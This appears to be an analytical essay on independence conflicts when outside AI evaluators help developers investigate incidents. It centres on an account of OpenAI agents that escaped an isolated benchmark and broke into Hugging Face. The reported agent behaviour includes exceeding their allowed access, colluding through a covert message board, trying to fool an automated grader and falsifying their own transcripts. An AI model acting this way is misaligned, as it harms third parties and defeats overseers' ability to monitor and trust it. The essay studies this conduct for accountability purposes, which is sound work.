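# Independence conflicts when AI auditors also help respond to incidents

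## Who checks AI developers, and what responding to an incident involves

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, let a few outside organisations, called external evaluators, test those models and review the evidence that the models are safe. An auditor has a narrower job, checking a developer against a stated standard and giving others an opinion they can rely on. Since the summer of 2026, some evaluators have also helped with incident response, notably after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incident response is everything people do after an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation, from stopping the incident to checking that it cannot happen again.

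Auditing an AI developer can conflict with helping it respond to an incident. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in spring and reports that its safeguards look adequate. In summer the same model, running as an agent inside the company, breaks into another firm's servers. The developer asks the evaluator to help, since few outsiders know the model as well. If the evaluator declines, the inquiry loses some of the best people for it. If it accepts, it may have to explain why its own spring report missed the problem, recommend a repair, and a few months later tell the public that the repair works. Whether it should help, and in what capacity, depends partly on how much it already needs the developer and partly on what exactly it would do in the response.

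### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

At present, nearly all of these organisations are better described as "evaluators" than "auditors". Ajeya Cotra, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing for herself, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of auditing. Companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without a standard to check against, an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on its own judgement, which gives readers more reason to ask what might bias it.

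METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and it lists incident investigations among its work. Most of its funding comes from donations. METR says its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute and that it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (model usage the companies don't charge for) in its evaluations, research and engineering. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get round them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and also markets a monitoring product called Watcher.

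None of them can examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In October, Anthropic went further by hosting six METR staff and giving them company equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This made them embedded assessors, which are evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

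OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warned that the access it had negotiated was not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce takes no payment, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides devices and desks, approves the individual staff and decides each request to see more, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was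 complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion as a result.

Commercial firms also depend on developers for fees. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. Accenture, the consultancy, is placing evaluators inside Anthropic at Anthropic's expense, although Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Losing one AI developer as a client would matter less to a consultancy with thousands of clients than to a specialist testing firm with only a handful of possible customers.

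Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because a firm whose findings go mainly to the developer's engineers is advising them, however well it does the work.

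Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are publicly funded, so they don't charge developers a fee, but they still need a developer's consent to test its models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

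*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors into three groups: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies and publicly appointed auditors. METR and Transluce fall into the second group with Accenture because the developer selected them, even though their funding compromises their independence far less. Across nine high-risk industries, Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were more heavily involved where potential harm to third parties was high, information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors. Advanced AI resembles aviation on most of these counts, but its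 auditing arrangements are looser than those for aviation or radio devices.

Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication during the autumn negotiations because they feared for their trade secrets, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The terms have since changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under a contract that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could only redact non-public information, yet it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's assessment drew on far more material than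 the single internal report read for the earlier review, so there was far more to remove. Incident investigators need the most sensitive records of all, so they should expect heavy redactions too.

### The stages of a response, and what a helper does in each

Developers already use outsiders in more than one role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three functions for third-party assessors. They can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff when it lacks expertise or people. The Forum acknowledges that the third function is less about evaluating safety claims. Incident response combines these functions within days, and sometimes one person performs more than one of them, so it helps to break the work down in more detail.

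An outside helper can observe, advise, decide or certify. Observers read records, run tests and report what they find, but leave the choices to others. Advisers recommend actions that the developer remains free to refuse. Helpers decide when they have the authority to order an action or when they carry it out themselves. They certify when they tell people outside the company that something is true, such as that a repair works, and intend those people to rely on it. Job titles don't reliably show which of these a helper is doing, since a "consultant" may only observe and an "independent observer" may end up certifying.

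| Stage | What happens | What the outside helper does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor, an employee or a victim notices something wrong | Observes |
| Containment | Staff end runs, revoke credentials or cut network access | Advises; the developer decides |
| Preserving evidence | Staff copy logs, transcripts and saved versions of the model | Advises on what to keep |
| Reconstruction | Investigators establish what the model did, and in what order | Observes |
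| Root-cause investigation | Investigators work out why, back through deployment and training | Observes; certifies if it vouches for the finding to outsiders |
| Notification | The developer tells victims, authorities and the public | Advises; the developer decides |
| Remediation | The developer changes training, permissions or monitoring | Advises |
| Checking the fix | Testers try to make the incident happen again | Certifies, if it publishes an opinion |

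Real incidents push people beyond the roles a careful helper would keep to, and this happens first during containment. An agent moving through somebody else's network can do more damage every minute, and an embedded assessor may be the person who spots it. An assessor who raises the alarm is still observing, but one who also has the credentials to end the run and uses them has made a decision, and somebody else will have to judge later whether the shutdown came in time. This doesn't justify letting the run continue, but it is a reason to record who did what.

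Containing an incident can conflict with preserving evidence. Shutting down a machine can erase the contents of its memory, and routine deletion schedules keep running during a crisis unless someone stops them. An experienced outsider can help because they know which records they will need later. With AI systems, those records include the model itself. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive points in its training. An investigator with the right checkpoint can put it in a copy of the original situation and see whether it does the same thing. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, this takes many attempts, and a failure to reproduce the incident proves little.

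Reconstructing an incident mostly means reading the transcripts that agents leave of their reasoning and of every command they issue. There are often more of these than a team could read unaided, and evaluators have the tools and experience to analyze them. Evaluators also need to talk to the engineers who were there, but they may not be free to publish what they learn. Under the terms of Apollo's OpenAI pilot, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Such a rule would restrict an incident inquiry more than an ordinary evaluation, because an inquiry often depends heavily on what people knew and when.

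Root-cause investigators try to establish why the model behaved as it did, including whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether someone gave the agent permissions it did not need, and why no monitor stopped it. The older kind of external test helps little with this. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside groups early checkpoints before deployment, a practice it dates to the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), answers that even a perfect test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing still holds. An investigator therefore needs training records that only the developer can supply.

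At this stage, collecting evidence also gradually becomes judging it. Stein and colleagues treat these as separate steps in their account of an audit. A helper who gives the developer a list of contributing causes, which may include the helper's own earlier tests, has made an observation, but if the helper also publishes the list as an independent finding and a regulator or customer acts on it, the helper has certified an explanation.

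The developer sends the notice and is responsible for getting it right. An outsider may correct a draft, but if the developer then writes in the notice that the outsider confirmed it, readers will mistake a few comments on a draft for an endorsement of the whole notice.

During remediation, an evaluator is only advising if the developer's engineers understand its proposals, such as a new monitor, well enough to reject them. If nobody at the company can assess the proposals and it adopts them all, the evaluator is making the decisions, even if the contract calls its role advisory. In both cases, the evaluator now has a stake in the result, which is evaluated in the last stage of the response.

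### Independence, the threats to it, and capture

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did, because audit firms also sold advice to the companies they audited. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes the profession's international code of ethics, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind is judgement free of pressure or interest. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt that judgement. An auditor needs both, because outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind and can only look at the auditor's ties.

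The code then classifies the ways in which independence fails. Four of its categories matter most here.

- A self-interest threat is the risk that money, access or standing sways an auditor's judgement. METR's head, Beth Barnes, admitted in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives"; at that time it still accepted donations from some AI company employees.
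- A self-review threat is the risk that an auditor goes easy on work it did or advised on. METR (2026) faced one in August, when it scanned its own evaluations for agents that had hacked third parties and reported no evidence of any.
- A familiarity threat is the risk that closeness to the people audited makes an auditor too trusting. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.
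- An advocacy threat is the risk that an auditor promotes a client's position until it can no longer judge that position fairly. An evaluator that helped to draft a developer's incident notice, and then defended the notice before a legislature, would face one.

The code's fifth category is intimidation, which is real or perceived pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively. In AI audits, the obvious source of such pressure is the developer's power to withdraw the auditor's access.

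A threat is a risk, and finding one does not show that anyone's judgement has been compromised. Accountants have to ask how serious the threat is, whether safeguards could reduce it to an acceptable level, and, if not, whether to decline the work. The size of a threat can be hard to judge. For example, Apollo's pilot at OpenAI asks, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier joint work, in which Apollo stress-tested training methods that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. Because Apollo tested these methods but did not design them, the self-review threat looks small. It would be larger if OpenAI had changed the methods on Apollo's advice.

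Anthropic's own test, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part better than most evaluators. Hardly any evaluator of an unreleased model could meet the operational part if it were read strictly.

Capture, which is slower and broader than any of these threats, is the process by which a watchdog comes to serve the interests of those it watches. Economists and political scientists have studied it mainly in government regulators. The watched companies hold the information, offer better-paid jobs and are the people the watchdog talks to most, so over some years it comes to share their sense of what is reasonable to ask, even if nobody takes a bribe. These conditions are easy to find in AI. Barnes complained in the same post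 that the pay on offer at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire turned the offer down. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in the autumn talks would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The measure is meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also tie each embedded team to a single developer.

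Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. The point about authority is right. METR works under a contract, whereas a bank examiner, the comparison Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has drawn, has legal authority. The case that METR's judgement is already compromised is weaker, because METR told its readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, which a captured evaluator would have had strong reason to hide. Incident response will test this openness more than evaluation does, because people who have spent several weeks helping a company out of trouble tend to adopt the company's view of it.

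## What outside evaluators can add: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The case for letting evaluators help with incidents rests largely on one example. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, the company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym in July to measure how well some of its models could hack. It ran the models as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents working on separate tasks found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked its models to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

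### METR's proposal

A security firm can usually establish which machines an intruder entered and what it took. In this incident the intruder was a model, so somebody also had to find out why it behaved as it did and whether it would do so again. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a plan for such inquiries, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is something a model tends to do, not just something it can do.

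METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR asks which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. It also asks how the agents' reasoning changed along the way, whether they tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its other questions are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address its root cause.

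To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved in similar situations again. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. These classifiers are AI models prompted to look for a particular behaviour, so that investigators can count how often it had happened before. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs.

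The proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower first inquiry could get basic facts to the public and other affected parties sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on the narrower kind of inquiry on 29 July, the day after the proposal appeared. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free tokens, mostly to have AI models read the evidence.

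METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely matched questions METR had proposed: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed.

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full message board of 1.2 million entries, but the board arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody could be sure what the search had missed. METR therefore warned in its first draft, sent to OpenAI on 1 August, that it could not draw confident conclusions.

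OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August. METR had already sent a detailed list of the additional data it wanted, but had offered to use the existing data if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because assembling everything would have taken much longer. The investigators used the second visit to work out when events in the transcripts had happened and which agents had written which messages. To check how much they were missing, they drew 100 messages at random. They found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and its own larger check put the coverage at roughly 30%. About two-thirds of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the evidence METR had used for its second draft.

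For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. With the earlier set, that made about 1,300. The investigators repeated their check on a fresh sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one and identified a likely author for six of the others. METR concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

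The extra data changed the findings and made them more secure. The investigators could not follow the agents' large joint projects from beginning to end until the third visit, when they also learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If METR had published after the first visit, readers would have learned neither. I think the best thing about the investigation is that the outsiders measured how much data they had not been shown, told OpenAI, and got most of it. OpenAI deserves credit too, since it could have ended the inquiry after two days.

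### What the investigators found, and what OpenAI found

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner, in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), reported that the operation was much larger than people had believed.

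The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of why the attack happened. OpenAI (2026) first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But because they had read the ExploitGym paper, they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators told Forlini (2026), for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that nearly all of the agents' effort had gone into this. This effort was wasted because the version of the test that OpenAI was running had no such check.

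This matters for preventing a recurrence. If agents break into a company to get test answers, a developer can make that less likely by keeping the answers out of reach. That would do little about agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the grader.

OpenAI's two August publications don't quite agree about what the agents were doing. In the technical report, OpenAI still describes them as looking for solutions online. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter OpenAI post issued the same day, also explains that most agents already had the answer and were reasoning about how to satisfy the scorer, which is much closer to METR's finding. OpenAI had read several of METR's drafts by then and acknowledges that METR's investigation informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's and METR's accounts also both rest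 on records that OpenAI supplied, so they don't independently confirm each other where they agree.

METR's counts show how common the agents' different responses to the attack were, which selected quotations can't. OpenAI quotes agents that recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. METR also found some of these, but of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

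The accounts are harder to reconcile on tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it had, in which an agent had falsified parts of the record of its actions, for example by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be true if the logs accurately recorded false output from the agents' tools, or if OpenAI was referring to different logs. Anyone relying on those transcripts for monitoring would want to know which explanation is correct, but neither METR nor OpenAI settles this.

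OpenAI covers much that METR does not, especially the role of training. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to its internal research model, which was mainly responsible for the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, which made them more likely to do it again. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through channels that OpenAI had not provided. The difficulty of the test made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

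OpenAI's account also includes the most uncomfortable facts about its own conduct. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the same kind of improvised board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter post it writes "should". An outsider who had examined the response could have told readers which word was right, but METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation process.

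OpenAI had brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, early in the response. OpenAI says CrowdStrike's job was to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on other third parties. CrowdStrike also helped identify changes to technology, policies and procedures that would reduce future risk, and OpenAI lists it among the experts retained to assist its lawyers. CrowdStrike therefore both checked OpenAI's findings and advised on the changes to make afterward, while METR and Redwood studied the models' behaviour and published under their own names.

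### What METR could not examine

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained that agents had first gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for a history of the attack on Hugging Face but much less so for an inquiry into the models' behaviour, because agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. METR could not check whether agents had gained administrator access to the service before 26 June, and it saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July.

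The investigators also had no access to the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable, perhaps even admirable, way to contain the model, but it meant that METR could not put the model back into a similar situation and see what it did, which was the first kind of access METR had asked for in July. OpenAI kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in restricted storage, so a later investigator could still run these experiments if OpenAI allowed it.

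Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, missed data, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

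METR saw no clear evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. The team probably needed AI help, but having an unrelated model reread a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have done this on OpenAI's own machines, so no transcripts would have reached a competitor.

Set against METR's July proposal, the August investigation looks like this:

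| What METR proposed | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Identify the models involved | Answered: about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Establish the conditions and safeguards | Partly answered: METR described the task and instructions, but could not assess how well safeguards worked |
| Trace the agents' reasoning | Answered |
| Look for deception | Answered with caveats: many attempts to get past automated checks, few aimed at people |
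| Look for collusion between copies | Answered in the most detail |
| Ask whether agents would have done worse elsewhere | Out of scope |
| Ask whether the incident was part of a pattern | Out of scope |
| Explain how training produced the behaviour | Out of scope; OpenAI gave its own account |
| Judge whether the planned remedies would work | Out of scope |
| Run the models and reproduce the behaviour | Not possible for the main model |
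| Read complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Run classifiers over training data | No; OpenAI searched its own training records |
| Retrain without parts of the data | No |

METR got most of what it wanted for describing the agents' behaviour, but almost nothing for explaining it. The only question about causes it could pursue was one OpenAI had added, about the benchmark, which other people had built. METR concluded that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat, and that running tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, had let them organise. That is surely part of the explanation. It would have been convenient for OpenAI to stop there, but it also discussed training. Readers have only OpenAI's word for everything it says about that.

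There was also reason to ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. OpenAI has since described agents reaching the internet during a test that Irregular ran. An investigator who may examine only one incident can't tell whether it was a rare event or an unusually visible case of a common problem.

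Leaving out remediation did have an advantage. In October, METR published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents. One METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. If METR's August inquiry had included advice on rebuilding that monitoring, METR could have ended up testing its own suggestions.

### Was the investigation independent?

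Some readers objected to calling this an independent investigation. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to the questions and selected the first batches of evidence. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it would decide whether to invite METR back for the next incident. The critics said that no one in aviation would accept such terms, and that OpenAI was getting the good publicity of an outside inquiry without submitting to one. A few argued that METR should have withdrawn or protested publicly once it was clear that the agents' behaviour had begun before the period it was studying.

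METR wrote in the report that bringing researchers in early is very valuable and that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". It noted that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised usage limits tenfold over the three visits, and made staff available at a busy time. METR also disclosed that concern for its relationships with developers had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

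The critics are right that the investigation was not independent in the way accident investigations are, because OpenAI, its subject, set its boundaries. OpenAI's description of it as "an independent investigation of model alignment issues" doesn't mention those boundaries, although METR set them out prominently. But the investigators do seem to have reached their own conclusions about the evidence they were given. They contradicted OpenAI's original explanation of the attack, reported falsified transcripts, and devoted pages to the weaknesses of their own methods. This doesn't prove that they were free of influence, but it does make some critics' comparison of the investigation to a whitewash look unfair.

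I think withdrawing would have been a mistake, at least in August. OpenAI would still have published its report, and the public would have had no outside count of the agents involved and a less accurate account of their motive. It makes more sense for an evaluator to threaten to withdraw while negotiating the terms than to withdraw in protest halfway through. METR had some bargaining power during the negotiations, since OpenAI announced the assessment on the day they reached agreement.

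The talk of precedent worries me more. Another developer could copy OpenAI's openness with transcripts, but it could equally copy the two-day visit, the short date range and the exclusion of training, and point out that METR had called the original excellent. METR's July proposal is a better standard for developers, and the next evaluator could ask for whatever the August terms left out of it.

### Speed, perishable evidence and scarce expertise

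Speed is a good argument for involving evaluators. METR arrived ten days after OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity and published four weeks later. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run then, so the findings could still affect a decision. An investigator who first had to be hired, cleared for access and taught how such agents work would probably have taken longer.

However, the speed of the investigation limited how thorough it could be. The team searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour but had little time to read the results of three of those searches, including the one on evading security checks. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them, but did not identify it. An outsider can produce a reliable first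 account within a month, but explaining how training led to the behaviour takes longer, so a quick inquiry should not be the only one.

The argument from perishable evidence is weaker than it first looks, although evidence was at risk. OpenAI erased the earlier message board from the running system when it rebuilt the internal service on 6 July, but says it had preserved the old storage. Technical resets wiped an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity. By the time OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so but couldn't rule it out.

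All of this happened before METR arrived, though, and arriving a week earlier would still have been too late for most of it. A rule agreed with evaluators in advance, about what to copy as soon as an alarm goes off, would have helped. The transcripts, for instance, recorded only roughly when each run began and ended. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action within its limits of time and computing power, so METR had to estimate the times. An evaluator who has struggled with such records once can tell a developer what to record next time without joining the response.

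Expertise is the most persuasive reason for involving outside evaluators. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Wijk and Cotra had led the work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, on what AI agents could get away with inside the companies that built them. They knew what to look for and knew from experience that AI models are unreliable analysts. OpenAI has people with similar skills, as it showed when it repeated METR's check on the missing data with a much larger sample, but its staff can't provide an outside view of the company. A security firm such as CrowdStrike would normally be hired to trace an intrusion, which takes different skills from working out what a model's reasoning reveals about its training.

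Very few people outside the developers can do this work, and most of them already evaluate the same companies' models. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before agents running on that model joined the attack on Hugging Face.

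## How dependence on the developer can shape findings

METR did not charge OpenAI for the August investigation, but it disclosed in a footnote that its relationships with developers had affected how it wrote the report. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with these companies and that it does not want to discourage them from volunteering information about incidents. The investigators also knew that their report might lead developers to keep outsiders away from the next serious incident. These concerns affected some decisions about drafting, edits and redactions. METR said it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

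The footnote gives two motives. METR needs companies to invite it back, which is an ordinary self-interest threat. It also believes that outside investigations benefit the public and that a harsh report could end them. Someone with no stake in METR's future might soften a sentence for the second reason alone. In a nonprofit, the two motives are hard to tell apart, even for the people who work there, because access serves both the organisation and its mission. The mission motive also has no obvious limit, since there will always be another incident for which a developer's goodwill could be useful.

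METR did not say what these judgement calls were. Its main findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether the calls concerned minor wording or how prominently METR presented its criticisms.

### What a developer controls when it pays no fee

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI controlled METR's access, evidence and computing credits, as well as what METR could publish. METR could measure the gaps in its data only because OpenAI gave it enough information to do so.

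The credits look most like a payment, since METR used about $400,000 worth in six days on site. They are less worrying than a fee of that size would be, because METR could not spend them on salaries and used them to read evidence about OpenAI's own agents. However, METR also uses free tokens from developers for its general research and engineering. Donors would otherwise have to fund that usage, and METR would miss the tokens if a developer cut them off.

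Developers can also offer less access than they promised. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR reported that the pilot OpenAI announced two months later was much more restrictive. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The evaluators could have refused the reduced terms, but they would then have had no access.

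### When softening a finding pays

A simple calculation helps to show which of these pressures matter. Suppose an evaluator can report an awkward finding either bluntly or mildly. Let *q* be the added chance of losing access if it is blunt, and *V* the value of that access. Bluntness then has an expected cost of *qV*. Let *d* be the chance that somebody exposes the softening, and *L* the loss of reputation that would follow. Mildness has an expected cost of *dL*. Softening therefore pays when

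*qV > dL*.

The numbers below are invented. Access is initially worth 100 units, a blunt report adds a 10% chance of losing it, and the evaluator would lose 150 units if exposed.

| Situation | *qV* (cost of bluntness) | *dL* (cost of softening) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves out a finding and need not mention the omission | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.04 × 150 = 6 | Softening |
| The evaluator must tell readers about any important redaction | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.20 × 150 = 30 | Bluntness |
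| The same rule applies, but the evaluator keeps the finding and describes it more gently | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.04 × 150 = 6 | Softening |
| The rule applies to an omission, and deeper access is worth four times as much | 0.10 × 400 = 40 | 0.20 × 150 = 30 | Softening |

In the first case, readers have no reason to suspect that anything is missing, so they learn of the omission only if someone leaks a draft. Under a duty to disclose redactions, the evaluator must either admit the omission or publish a statement that people at both organisations would know was false. With the original value of access, blunt reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes about 7%.

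A rule requiring disclosure of redactions does much less about changes in tone. OpenAI gave METR feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those changes were surely improvements, because OpenAI's engineers knew the systems better than the investigators did. But the redaction statement at the top of the report covers only information that OpenAI removed. If a sentence had been changed from "OpenAI failed to" to "OpenAI did not", no rule on redactions would have required METR to disclose the change.

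Deeper access makes an embedded assessor better informed, but it also gives the assessor more to lose. In the last row, where access is worth 400 units, the chance of exposure has to reach about 27% before being blunt is in the assessor's interest. Disclosure rules that were good enough for an occasional outside test may therefore be too weak for a team that has spent months inside the company.

A disclosure notice could also backfire by annoying the developer. If it raised the added chance of losing access from 10% to 30%, the evaluator in the second row would only break even. This is a good reason to put the right to disclose in the contract, because a developer that has agreed to such notices in advance can't easily treat one as a betrayal.

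Nobody knows the real values, though METR's history with Anthropic gives a hint about *q*. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic let METR staff start an eleven-week assessment. The blunt review therefore did not end METR's access, and it may even have helped, because praise from an evaluator that never objects is worth little to a developer.

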